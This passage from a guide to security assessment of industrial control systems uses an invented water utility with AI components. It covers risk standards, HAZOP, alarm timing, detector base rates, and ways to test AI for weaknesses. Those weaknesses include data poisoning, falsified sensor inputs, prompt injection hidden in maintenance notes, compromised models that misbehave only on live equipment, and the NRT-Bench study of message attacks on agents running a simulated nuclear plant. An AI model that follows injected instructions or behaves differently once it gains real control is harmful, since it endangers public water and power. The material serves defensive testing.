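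The grid operator documents two uses of its forecast. Staff may use it to plan the coming hours, and because of this use the server stays outside the CIP definition. The operator would have to classify the server again before connecting the forecast to automatic dispatch, even if the model stayed the same.

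## Vulnerability analysis of a control network

After classifying its components, the water utility knows which to protect first, but it needs a vulnerability analysis to find out how an attacker could reach them. Much of this analysis is the same with or without AI, because component B runs on an ordinary server and sends its setpoints over an ordinary network.

The analysis depends on keeping four ideas apart. The operators of the dosing PLC share one password, which is a vulnerability. A threat is someone or something that could exploit it, such as a dismissed contractor or an employee who changes the wrong setting by accident. Exposure is how easily the threat can reach the vulnerability. It is high if the PLC is on the public internet and low if people can reach it only from a locked room. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging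 ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) gives a simplified formula:

risk = consequence × likelihood

If the utility takes the PLC off the internet, its exposure falls, but the vulnerability remains because a contractor in the control room could still use the shared password.

### From the inventory to the test bench

The analysis starts with an asset inventory, a structured list of the utility's systems, hardware and software. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with EPA and other agencies, explains how to make one. The owner defines the scope, identifies the assets, records their attributes, sorts them by importance and function, and keeps the list current. For a PLC, useful attributes include the model, firmware version, network address and the pump it controls. For component B, whose software and weights are already in the configuration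 baseline, the utility should add the data it reads and every device it can write to. Someone must also inspect the sites in person, because a forgotten modem at a reservoir won't be in the records.

The next step is a network map showing which assets can exchange messages and by what route. According to *CISA Offers Guidance for Securing OT Systems*, a follow-up guide explains how to build this map from the inventory and manufacturers' lists of the software in their products. The map can reveal indirect routes. For example, if B takes its readings from the historian, someone who alters the historian's data can influence the chlorine dose without logging in to the PLC.

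Analysts then compare the inventory with published vulnerabilities, mainly those in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and suppliers' notices. A match needs checking, because the flaw may be in a function that the utility has switched off. The lack of a match is even less conclusive, because many older controllers have no login and accept commands from any device on their network, and such a design may have no CVE entry. The list may include a flaw in the code library that runs B's model, but it is unlikely to include a set of readings that makes this particular model output a bad dose.

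In passive monitoring, a switch or a dedicated tap copies network traffic to a separate computer, which records which devices communicate with each other and often identifies the equipment. This computer sends nothing to the controllers, so it cannot disturb them. Over a month, monitoring might reveal another computer writing setpoints to the dosing PLC when only B and the SCADA server should do so. It will miss silent devices and traffic that does not pass through the switch or tap, and it cannot show whether a properly sent setpoint from B is sensible.

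Active testing finds more because the tester sends messages and studies the replies, but it can stop a running process. An ordinary scanner contacts every address on a network, tries thousands of ports on each, and sometimes sends malformed messages to test how devices respond. An office server can easily handle this traffic, but an older PLC may allow only a few connections at once and use one small processor for both its control program and its network messages.

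Suppose a PLC's program needs 40 milliseconds per cycle, and a built-in timer stops the PLC if a cycle takes longer than 150 milliseconds. If replying to a vulnerability scanner takes another 120 milliseconds, the cycle lasts 160 and the timer stops the PLC. The scanner can also use up the PLC's connections and shut out the SCADA server, or crash the PLC with a message that its software cannot handle.

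Testers therefore use spare equipment where they can. *Common Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems* (US Department of Homeland Security, 2011) describes how the department's teams reviewed network diagrams and firewall rules at working sites but did hands-on testing only on a duplicate of the system. The invented utility could do this on a small scale with a spare PLC of the same model and firmware, a copy of B's server and simulated sensor readings. The results apply to the live plant only as far as the test setup matches it, so the engineers have to compare the settings of the two first. Searching B's model for damaging inputs requires different methods.

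### What a CVSS score leaves out

By this point the utility may have a list of a hundred flaws and one engineer to fix them. Most published flaws come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score measures how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly the attack would affect the computer. Version 3.1 has two parts for a flaw whose effects stay within one component:

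impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The other four values depend on where the attacker has to be (V), how complex the attack is (X), what access rights it needs (P) and whether a user must help (U). The base score is zero if the impact is zero. Otherwise, it is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

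One hypothetical flaw gives full control of the historian to anyone who can reach it over a wide-area network. Another lets any device on the plant's local network change the dosing PLC's setpoint without logging in.

| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Rating | Worst physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical | None directly, if nothing that controls the plant uses its data |
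| Dosing PLC | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium | Unsafe water |

The PLC's flaw scores lower because an attacker needs to be on the local network and the flaw affects only integrity. The calculation does not take into account what the PLC controls, in this case chlorine.

A utility can adjust the score for its own circumstances, and version 4.0 lets it mark a flaw as dangerous to people. The supplier cannot do this in the base score because it doesn't know what each customer's controller is connected to. The base score is still useful for comparing flaws in similar equipment, but an engineer who repaired everything in score order would fix the historian before the chlorine pump.

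### What official reviews have found

Official findings on vulnerabilities in US water systems depend heavily on how reviewers looked for them. The best-known figure is that 9% of 1,062 large systems had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024), it comes from a passive scan of the systems' public-facing networks, which covered more than 75,000 internet addresses and 14,400 domain names, with results dated 8 October 2024.

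The 97 systems in this group serve about 26.6 million people. The scan put another 211 systems, serving 82.7 million, at medium or low risk because outsiders could see open portals. Systems in both groups are larger on average than those in the full sample, serving roughly 274,000 and 392,000 people each, compared with 182,000. Size may explain part of the difference, because large systems have more addresses where faults can occur and the scores depended partly on how often a problem appeared.

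The scan could not show whether an attacker could reach a pump. Its categories included email security, and it would not have detected a controller behind a firewall. The inspector general nevertheless warned that attackers who exploited the weaknesses could disrupt service or cause irreparable physical damage. The sample was also a small part of the sector, which has tens of thousands of systems, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. The sample excluded systems serving fewer than 50,000 people, so it would have included the invented utility but not Braham.

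Inspectors who visit a site find different problems. EPA's enforcement alert of 20 May 2024 reported that over 70% of inspected systems broke the rules, and described unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. The inspector general repeats the percentage without giving the number of inspections. In a November 2022 report, the same office found that EPA was not reviewing the quality of utilities' risk assessments, so a certified assessment could have been poor.

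Poor password management was already the most common configuration problem at the working sites in DHS's 2011 summary of security assessments, followed by weak firewall rules and network design. The summary drew on 15 assessments of products and working sites from 2004 to 2008 and three more product assessments in 2009 and 2010. DHS cautioned that its teams were looking for the most serious weaknesses and not collecting statistics, so the ranking is only a rough guide even for its time.

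### The IEC 62443-3-2 procedure

A list of weaknesses doesn't tell a utility how much protection each part of the plant needs. Part 3-2 of IEC 62443, published as IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), contains a procedure for deciding this:

1. Define the system under consideration, including its boundary and every point of access.
2. Make an initial estimate of the risk.
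3. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
4. Compare the initial risk with the risk the owner can tolerate.
5. Where the initial risk is too high, assess each zone and conduit in detail and set its target security level.
6. Document the resulting security requirements.
7. Obtain the owner's approval.

The boundary in the first step should run from the field sensors to the link with the office network. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, it should also include any cloud service that performs a control function. If B's supplier ran the model on its own servers, those servers would be part of the system.

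For the initial estimate, the analysts consider only the worst consequence and assume that an attack succeeds, so its likelihood is one. This method is quick, and it suits AI components because nobody has useful statistics on how often attackers target dosing models. The utility can see at once that the dosing equipment needs a detailed assessment. The utility treats the link between the dosing zone and the SCADA server as a conduit.

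In the detailed assessment, the analysts list the threats and vulnerabilities of each zone and estimate the consequence and likelihood as if there were no countermeasures. They use this unmitigated risk to set the target level. Then they estimate the risk again with the existing countermeasures included, which gives the residual risk. If it is too high, they add countermeasures and repeat the calculation. Someone must accept the residual risk, and the owner's approval in the last step records who did.

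The standard leaves the owner to define the scale of consequences, and a scale copied from another organization can badly understate a loss. An example scale reproduced by the alliance rates a financial loss above $500 million as high and one above $5 million as medium. On that scale, if the hypothetical utility lost its entire yearly revenue of $20 million, the loss would be rated medium.

The detailed assessment can also list too many threats. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, by the safety engineer Patrick O'Brien, describes plant owners who had to review more than 300 possible routes of attack. The people who understood the plant could not follow the terms, so the long list did not make the analysis more complete. O'Brien recommends starting with six broad routes: people, the supply chain, communications, physical access,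 software and hardware. Operators can discuss these in their own words and add detail where it matters.

### Starting from the physical harm

Safety engineers have older methods that begin with what could go wrong in the process. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes one part of a plant at a time and applies guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE to each quantity. "LESS" applied to a chlorine reading means the analyser shows less chlorine than the water contains. The team then records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed the method for accidents in the 1960s, but a team can add a second column to its records for attacks.

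| Chlorine reading: LESS than actual | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Dirt on the analyser | Someone falsifies the reading before it reaches the PLC |
| Consequence | The PLC adds too much chlorine | The same, possibly with the alarms silenced too |
| Safeguards | Regular calibration, a second analyser, a SCADA alarm | A second analyser on separate wiring, chlorine tests by hand |

The accident column is already worrying because, if the reading sticks below the setpoint, the accumulated error in the PLC's control rule keeps growing and drives the pump towards full speed. The attack column adds the possibility that someone deliberately makes two safeguards fail together.

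In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) examined the same difference in the controls of a dam's spillway gate, which releases water when the reservoir is too full. Their conventional HAZOP produced 18 deviations across five quantities, from the measured water level to the status shown to operators. They then reconsidered two of the deviations as parts of one attack, in which a false low reading keeps the gate closed while missing alarms keep the operators from noticing. The conventional table listed these deviations in separate rows, and a HAZOP table has no way to connect them. Two level sensors would not help if both sent their readings over the network the attacker controlled.

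A bow-tie diagram makes the safeguards easier to see. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the harm. For the invented utility, the unwanted event is that the plant loses control of the chlorine dose. The causes include a false reading, a bad setpoint from B and a faulty pump, and the consequences are over-chlorinated water or water that is not properly disinfected.

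| Barrier | Side | Does it work if an attacker controls the network? |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA check that two analysers agree | Left | No |
| Limit on the setpoint in the PLC program | Left | Only if the attacker cannot change the program |
| SCADA alarm for high or low chlorine | Right | No |
| Chlorine test by hand | Right | Yes |
| Hand-operated valve that closes off the treated-water tank | Right | Yes |

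If each of the first three barriers fails once in ten times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But an attacker who can change both the SCADA server and the PLC program defeats all three every time. Frempong-Kore and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the spillway, where intrusion detection, checks on sensor data and the operators' alarms could all depend on one network. An ordinary bow-tie diagram shows them as separate boxes. The last column of the table corrects this, and a utility can add that column in an afternoon.

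The study analyses a representative gate on paper, without testing the attack on equipment. It covers only two of the 18 deviations in full, so it demonstrates a method but doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. It also describes a real case from April 2025, when attackers opened the gates of the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway through an operator screen that was reachable from the internet and had a weak password. About 7.2 million litres escaped over four hours before the operators regained control. The river was low and nobody was hurt.

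Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory, goes further by assuming that a skilled attacker will get in. The owner first picks the few events it could not tolerate. A team then maps the equipment, people and suppliers behind each one and works out what an attacker would need to know and control. Finally, engineers look for a change to the plant that makes the event impossible or much less harmful. At the utility, this could be a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. But muddy flood water may need more chlorine than the small pump can supply. CCE also takes expert time and covers only the worst events, so it can't replace the routine search for weak passwords.

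These methods suit component B well. A HAZOP team can ask what happens if B's setpoint is too high, too low or missing without a specification of how B chooses it. For C, the team can ask what happens if a work order names the wrong valve. Component A is mainly a safeguard, so the team has to ask what happens if it stays silent.

### Alarms that come too late

A barrier can also work as designed but act too late to help. In *RISK*, published in September, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) studied attacks that use up the time or space needed for recovery before anyone detects them. Their program reads a plant's control logic, alarm rules, recovery procedures and operating records. A language model then proposes ways an attacker might shift the process while staying within its configured limits. The program checks each proposal against the plant's rules and runs it on a software copy of the controllers.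 Once the alarm sounds, the simulated attacker loses access and normal recovery begins.

In their water example, a tank holds 100 units and the alarm sounds at 90. Because the control system checks and responds only at intervals, the level has reached 96 by the time recovery starts. The inlet valve takes about three seconds to close, during which the water rises at 1.5 units a second:

96 + (3 × 1.5) = 100.5

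The tank overflows even though the alarm and the operator both do what they should. An engineer can use the same arithmetic to set the alarm, by multiplying the fastest possible rate of rise by the total delay and leaving at least that much room between the alarm level and the overflow level.

In 392 of 517 scenarios across three test systems, it was too late to recover when the alarm came. Recovery could not finish in time in 222 of these scenarios, and the recovery steps created a new hazard in the other 170. The researchers then reran the same scenarios with general improvements, such as earlier alarms and limits on how fast equipment could move.

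| Test system | Scenarios | Too late at first | Too late after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 188 | 137 | 38 |
| Chemical processing | 171 | 132 | 39 |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 | 34 |
| Total | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) |

The 76% comes from a program that searched for exactly this kind of failure, so it is not the share of real attacks that would succeed. Two existing attack generators, designed for other purposes, produced such cases only 7% and 8% of the time. The 21% may be too low for a determined attacker, because the researchers did not search for new scenarios against the improved settings. The test systems had no independent safety systems. An automated program carried out the recovery, so the tests don't show what an experienced operator might improvise. In the water system's late-recovery cases, however, the median time left when the alarm came was seven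 seconds, which gives an operator little chance to improvise.

The researchers also applied the program offline to the steam boiler of a working fertiliser plant, using 12 days of records. It found a case in which recovery would start correctly but too late to keep the boiler running. The boiler's protection system would then shut it down, causing an unplanned stoppage rather than an explosion. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance to include intervening earlier and checking that the valves respond.

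Better detection alone did not solve the problem. When Abbas and colleagues replayed the 392 cases with two published attack detectors, one acted in time in 28% of them and the other in 20%. The invented utility should therefore judge component A by how much time is left when it raises an alarm, as well as by how many faults it catches. If treated water reaches the first customer 90 minutes after dosing and staff need 30 minutes to close off the tank, A has an hour to raise the alarm. A hand test every four hours will often be too late, although the bow-tie lists it as a working barrier.

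### Language models as assessors' tools

The late-recovery study also measured how much a language model contributed as an assistant with and without information about the plant. When the model was given the plant's rules and operating patterns, 76% of the evaluated scenarios were genuine late-recovery cases, compared with 14% when it was given only a description of the goal. The model was useful for generating ideas, but it needed good information about the plant and a separate program to test each idea.

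Other trials rely more on experts' opinions. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, gave 12 safety and security experts a locally run model that could search 33 documents, including a risk assessment based on IEC 62443. Each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes using it to assess autonomous forestry machines. They found it helpful for writing first drafts, listing threats and checking for omissions, but wanted a person to verify the results. Eleven of the 12 worked for the same company. The model, Llama 2 7B, dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current ones, so the experts' doubts about its accuracy may be out of date. There is still good reason to run a model locally, because a utility that sends its network map to an outside service discloses the information an attacker would most want.

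Old plants often lack an accurate map of their control network. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs a system's design from incomplete diagrams, then identifies threats and estimates risks. Fourteen practitioners judged the tool useful and reliable, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a real plant, because a reconstructed connection can look plausible and not exist. Engineers can use the output as a list of connections to check on site.

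Models do better on narrow questions with short answers. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Unveil the Role of Windows Common Configuration* (Bicudo, Rabello and colleagues, 2026) examines which Windows settings help to meet which requirements of IEC 62443. A simple text-matching model produced 3,020 candidate pairs, of which human reviewers accepted only 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, agreed with the reviewers in 95.6% of cases, but agreement fell to 73.4% on pairs they had marked "maybe". A utility could reasonably let a model sort the clear cases and have its engineer review the doubtful ones.

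### Would two teams agree?

Having two expert teams assess the same plant separately would directly show how far they agree, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. There is reason to expect differences, since DHS adapted its method to each system and warned that a vulnerability missing from a system's report might still exist on that system.

Teams are most likely to disagree about likelihood. O'Brien reports that experts are split over how to treat it because records of past incidents are poor. Some set the likelihood of every attack to one and rank by consequence alone, while others estimate it cautiously from the skill and access an attacker would need. Both approaches are consistent with IEC 62443-3-2, but they can produce different rankings. Suppose a chlorine overdose has a consequence of 100 and a likelihood of 0.01, while ransomware on the SCADA server has a consequence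 of 20 and a likelihood of 0.2. The first group would rank the overdose higher, by 100 to 20, whereas the second, which multiplies consequence by likelihood, would rank the ransomware higher, by 4 to 1.

The utility could measure agreement itself by giving two assessors the same 20 scenarios and asking which risks are tolerable. If they agree on 16, the rate of 80% sounds high, but some of that is luck. If each calls 70% of the scenarios tolerable, they would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

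κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The assessors' level of agreement is about halfway between what chance would produce and perfect agreement. The four scenarios on which they differ are worth an hour's discussion. If they disagree about likelihood, the utility may have to record both estimates. If they disagree about the consequence, one of them has probably misunderstood the plant, and an operator can usually tell them which one.

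## Testing an AI component for weaknesses

After the conventional vulnerability analysis, an assessor still has to search for sensor readings that make component B's model output too low a chlorine dose. Such a fault involves no coding error, and the supplier may not know about it.

Such a fault is still a vulnerability if an attacker can produce the readings that trigger it, B responds with a harmful setpoint, and nothing between B and the pump blocks that setpoint. If the readings come from an analyser wired directly to B's server inside a locked building, a flood might trigger the fault, but an outsider would struggle to. If they arrive by radio from an unstaffed reservoir, an attacker may be able to falsify them, and the fault becomes a vulnerability. A model can therefore be vulnerable at one plant and not at another, so its supplier cannot list its vulnerabilities the way it lists software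 flaws.

### Six kinds of weakness

The most familiar kind of weakness is a flaw in the software around the model. B needs a program to load its weights, a library to do the arithmetic and a connection to the plant's data. An attacker can exploit a flaw in any of these without knowing anything about machine learning. A model file can also carry malicious code. The assessor lists the programs, looks for published flaws in them and checks who can log in to the server. The same applies to the other two components, and C also needs software to connect it to its tools.

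Corrupted training data mainly threatens A and B, which learn from the utility's own records. If an intruder was already altering pressure readings when the historian stored them, A may learn that the altered pattern is normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines this kind of contamination. A badly calibrated analyser can also corrupt a month of readings without any attack. The assessor finds out who could write to the historian during the training period. If some weeks look suspicious, an engineer can retrain the model without them and compare the two versions on the same test inputs.

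An attacker can also falsify live sensor readings without altering the training data. The aim would be to make a real fault look normal to a component that detects faults, or to push the setpoint up or down in a component that calculates it. The assessor uses a computer to search for such readings within the range each sensor can show, and counts how many sensors an attacker would have to control. If one false chlorine reading is enough for the attack to work but a false temperature reading has little effect, the engineer knows to protect the chlorine signal first.

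C is the only component that reads ordinary text, so only C is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads. C also receives its own instructions as text, so it may process the hidden instructions as its own. The assessor lists everyone who can write text that C might read, including contractors who enter maintenance notes. A tester then places a harmless instruction in each source and, because C's answers vary, counts how often C follows it over many attempts.

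A compromised supplier could introduce any of these weaknesses before the component arrives, and all three components are exposed to this risk. Comparing the delivered file's hash with the supplier's proves only that nobody altered the file on the way. The assessor therefore asks who at the supplier can change the model, which public models and datasets it started from, and how updates reach the plant. Testing a copy may not reveal a compromise. *MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) studied compromised applications on PLCs, including some that behaved normally on a software copy of the controller and misbehaved only on the live one.

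Finally, a model can be wrong when conditions fall outside the range of its training data. The assessor compares the extremes in that data with those the plant could face, including combinations, since B's training data may include cold water and muddy water but never both at once. A and the grid operator's load forecast need the same check. These errors can occur without an attacker, but an attacker who knew that B handled flood water badly could wait for a storm before attacking the rest of the plant.

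### Using MITRE ATLAS as a checklist

An assessor who relies on memory will miss some of the ways to exploit these weaknesses. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CISA and its partners recommend using it alongside ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. ATT&CK also covers industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release links advice on detecting attacks on these systems to particular kinds of equipment.

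In ATLAS, tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques are ways to achieve them. The July release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen, such as gathering information about the victim or stealing data, are familiar from conventional attacks. The two specific to AI are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a similar model to practise on.

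Some of MITRE's definitions are wider than a utility might expect. Access to a model includes access to the physical place where sensors collect its data, so a person who can tamper with the water flowing past B's analyser has access to B without touching a computer. The "impact" tactic includes eroding confidence in an AI system, which an attacker could do to A by causing false alarms until the operators ignored it. MITRE counts poisoned training data as a way to keep a foothold after the victim changes its passwords, so after an intrusion the utility would have to check the historian's records before using them to retrain A or B.

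ATLAS labels techniques by the type of AI they affect and by maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest maturity label, Feasible, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated and Realized require stronger evidence. An engineer with little time could start with the Realized techniques for predictive AI when assessing A and B, and those for generative or agentic AI when assessing C. Feasible techniques still matter for B because few plants let a model write setpoints, so attackers have had little opportunity to try them there.

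MITRE's ATLAS catalogue had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in the May 2026 release (MITRE, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has expanded its coverage of agents. The growth is partly due to the work MITRE and its partners have put into the catalogue, so it doesn't measure how much the danger has increased. Because the catalogue changes so often, an assessment should record which release the assessor used.

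ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems, but an assessor still has to work out what each attack would do to the water. The HAZOP table from the earlier analysis helps because it already connects a wrong reading or setpoint to its physical consequences.

### Testing in stages

To find out whether a suspected weakness is real, the utility has to test the component, ideally without endangering the supply. CISA and its partners advise starting on dedicated test equipment, where simple tests are quick to repeat, then moving to more realistic setups and only later to the live plant. For B, this could involve four stages.

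| Stage | What it can show about B | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How B's setpoints compare with the operators' over years of past conditions | How the water would have responded to B's setpoints |
| Simulator | How B and the process affect each other, including in floods and attacks | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether a real PLC handles B's commands correctly and in time | How real water, pipes and sensors behave |
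| Live readings without authority | How B copes with current sensors and conditions | What happens once B's doses change the readings it receives |

A tester can replay years of recorded operation in hours. But suppose B recommends 1.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre for a day when the operators used 2.0. Every later reading reflects the operators' dose, so the tester cannot tell whether 1.8 would have left enough chlorine at the far end of the pipes. A doesn't have this problem because it never changes the process. Past records are therefore good for counting A's false alarms, but they may contain too few real faults to show how many it would detect.

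An AI component can be tested in a simulator that responds to its decisions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes tests of learned grid controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator that models power flows and the heating limits of lines. The larger test grid has 59 lines and 37 loads. Each run ends when overloads bring down the grid or after 200 steps, whichever comes first. Such a run can expose a controller that causes cascading failures, but a controller that slowly wears out equipment could pass.

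In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real controller to a simulated process. The utility could use its spare dosing PLC to see what happens when B sends a setpoint late, in the wrong units or outside the permitted range. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up the work when testers don't need to model physical effects.

In the last stage, B receives live readings and computes setpoints that nobody uses, as in the shadow mode planned for the Los Angeles County study. A year of this covers each season once, but if serious floods occur in one year out of five, there is an 80% chance that the year will not include one. A component built to misbehave could also wait to do so until it has real control. The first weeks of real control are therefore still a test, and operators need to supervise them closely.

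After retraining B, the utility should at least repeat the tests on recorded data and in the simulator. It needs to repeat the hardware tests only if the connection to the PLC or the range of B's commands has changed.

### What testbed studies have found

Most published tests of detectors like A use a few public datasets. Two come from small working plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) has six treatment stages, and Water Distribution (WADI) stores water and delivers it to consumer tanks. HAI, the closest of these datasets to a power system, comes from a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. The BATADAL dataset, from a competition between attack-detection algorithms, is based on a simulated water distribution network.

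*Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describe the three physical testbeds.

| Dataset | Variables | Normal data | Attacks | Share of test readings that are anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 36 over 4 days | 12.1% |
| WADI | 123 to 127, depending on the count | 14 days | 15 over 2 days | 5.8% |
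| HAI | 86 | Four recordings | 50 in two recordings | 4.0% |

Detectors are usually trained only on normal data, so every attack in the test is new to the model. However, developers know the published attacks and can adjust a design until it detects them. *PhaseNet++* (2026) reduces this problem by setting the alarm threshold without using the attack data. A utility could go further by creating some test faults for its own plant and never showing them to the supplier.

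The scoring can also make a detector look better than it is. Under a common rule called point adjustment, which *PhaseNet++* rejects, flagging one reading during an attack counts as flagging the whole attack. Consider a program that flags 1% of readings at random. In an attack that lasts 300 readings, the probability that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The program would get full credit for nearly every attack of that length without having learned anything. Suppliers should therefore state both the score and how they calculated it.

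Performance also differs between plants. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports results for one detector on both Singapore testbeds. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

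The detector's F1 score was 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, where it was still the best of the methods compared. The study partly attributes the drop to three of WADI's 15 attacks, which changed the readings by less than their normal variation. Any result based on only 15 attacks is also uncertain. If a detector caught 12 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%, even if the 15 were a random sample of all attacks.

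The comparison shows how one design performs at two plants, but it doesn't show how the design performs when a single plant changes. The invented utility can test this with its own records by training A on data from before a pump replacement and counting the false alarms A raises on data from the month after.

Live plants have provided less evidence. In *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025) staged eight events at Purdue University's research reactor, including falsified signals, floods of network traffic and a shutdown button that didn't work. These produced one normal state and 13 abnormal ones. The best method achieved an F1 score of 100% in most tests, on data that included the noise of a real plant.

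This is good evidence that a model can recognise known kinds of trouble. But the model learned from examples of these events, so the result is little evidence that it can recognise new ones. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could not alter the field sensors or interfere with the AI, so the test did not cover deliberate manipulation of the detector. Some attacks also disrupted data collection, so a detector may lose its inputs during an attack, when it is most needed.

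An attack can also use only normal-looking values. Abbas and Xu tested 15 attacks on manufacturing, chemical and water-treatment systems in which a compromised application changed a PLC's variables but kept them within their permitted ranges. Their tool caught all 15 because it checks the application behind each change against a list of permissions, and it raised no false alerts in 59,810 legitimate updates. The tool depends on the operator's list being correct, and it would not flag a bad chlorine setpoint from B, which has permission to write setpoints. The utility should include harmful changes within normal ranges when it tests A, since a detector tested only on extreme values may miss them.

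### Why most of component A's alarms would be false

Anomalies make up between 4% and 12% of the test readings in the three datasets, but they are far rarer at a working utility. Suppose that A checks the plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal checks. It would raise about 526 false alarms a year. If there are two real events and A detects 90% of such events, the share of its alarms that are real is

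(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 525,600 × 0.001) = 1.8 / 527.4 ≈ 0.0034

About 1 alarm in 290 would be real. A supplier could truthfully call this detector 99.9% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong in only two of the year's checks.

The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate, assuming that an operator spends 15 minutes on each false alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a year | Operator time a year | Alarms that are real |
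|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,256 | 1,314 hours | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 526 | 131 hours | 1 in 290 |
| 0.01% | 53 | 13 hours | 1 in 30 |
| 0.001% | 5 | 1.3 hours | 1 in 4 |

The first row is realistic for some research detectors. *PhaseNet++* sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of its validation scores, so about 1% of similar normal data would trigger an alarm. The detector that scored 0.832 on SWaT had a recall of 0.766, so its precision was about 91%. Since 12.1% of the readings were anomalous, its false-positive rate was about 1%. If the same detector ran once a minute at the invented utility and caught both real events, only about 1 alarm in 2,700 would be real. Its precision would fall from 91% to less than 0.1% because real events are much rarer there than in SWaT.

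The calculation treats every flagged minute as a separate alarm, which is often too pessimistic. If each false alarm lasted 30 minutes, the 526 flagged minutes would make up about 18 episodes, and roughly 1 episode in 11 would be real. The utility should therefore ask how many separate alarms its operators would see each week. It could also have A wait for five abnormal checks in a row, which would remove many momentary errors but use about four of the 60 minutes A has to raise an alarm.

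Proving a low false-positive rate is easier than proving a high detection rate. By the 3/n bound, the utility needs 300,000 normal checks without a false alarm to support a rate below 0.001%. At one check a minute, that is about seven months of records, which the utility can replay in a day. However, the bound assumes independent trials, and consecutive minutes are not independent. With two real faults a year, it would take 15 years to collect 30.

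CISA and its partners advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of real events. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. A utility with one control room could easily spend more effort checking an AI component's alarms than the component saves.

### Language-model agents in simulated control rooms

Tests of language-model agents need to follow a whole task, because an agent can cause harm through a series of individually reasonable steps. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) put a team of five agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. One agent held command, others looked after particular parts of the plant, and a safety adviser reviewed their decisions. Attackers could only send messages, either posing as outsiders, colleagues or suppliers, or speaking through a compromised assistant program. They had up to ten turns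 to adapt to what happened.

An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, at which point the run ended. The result came from the simulator, so it did not depend on using another model to evaluate the conversation. The researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four leading models. Depending on the model, 13 to 18 sessions (8.7% to 12.1%) caused such a loss. The difference between the best and worst models is small enough that it could be due to chance.

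At least one of the four models failed in about a third of the sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. This is roughly what we would expect if each model failed independently in a tenth of the sessions, since 1 − 0.9⁴ is about 34%. An attack's success on one model is therefore little evidence that it will work on another. If C's supplier replaced its model with one that had the same overall failure rate, much of the utility's list of dangerous messages could be out of date.

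Defences were just as unpredictable. The same safety filters or safety adviser reduced successful attacks on one model and increased them on another. A utility therefore needs to test a supplier's protection together with the model it will protect, even if that protection worked with a previous model.

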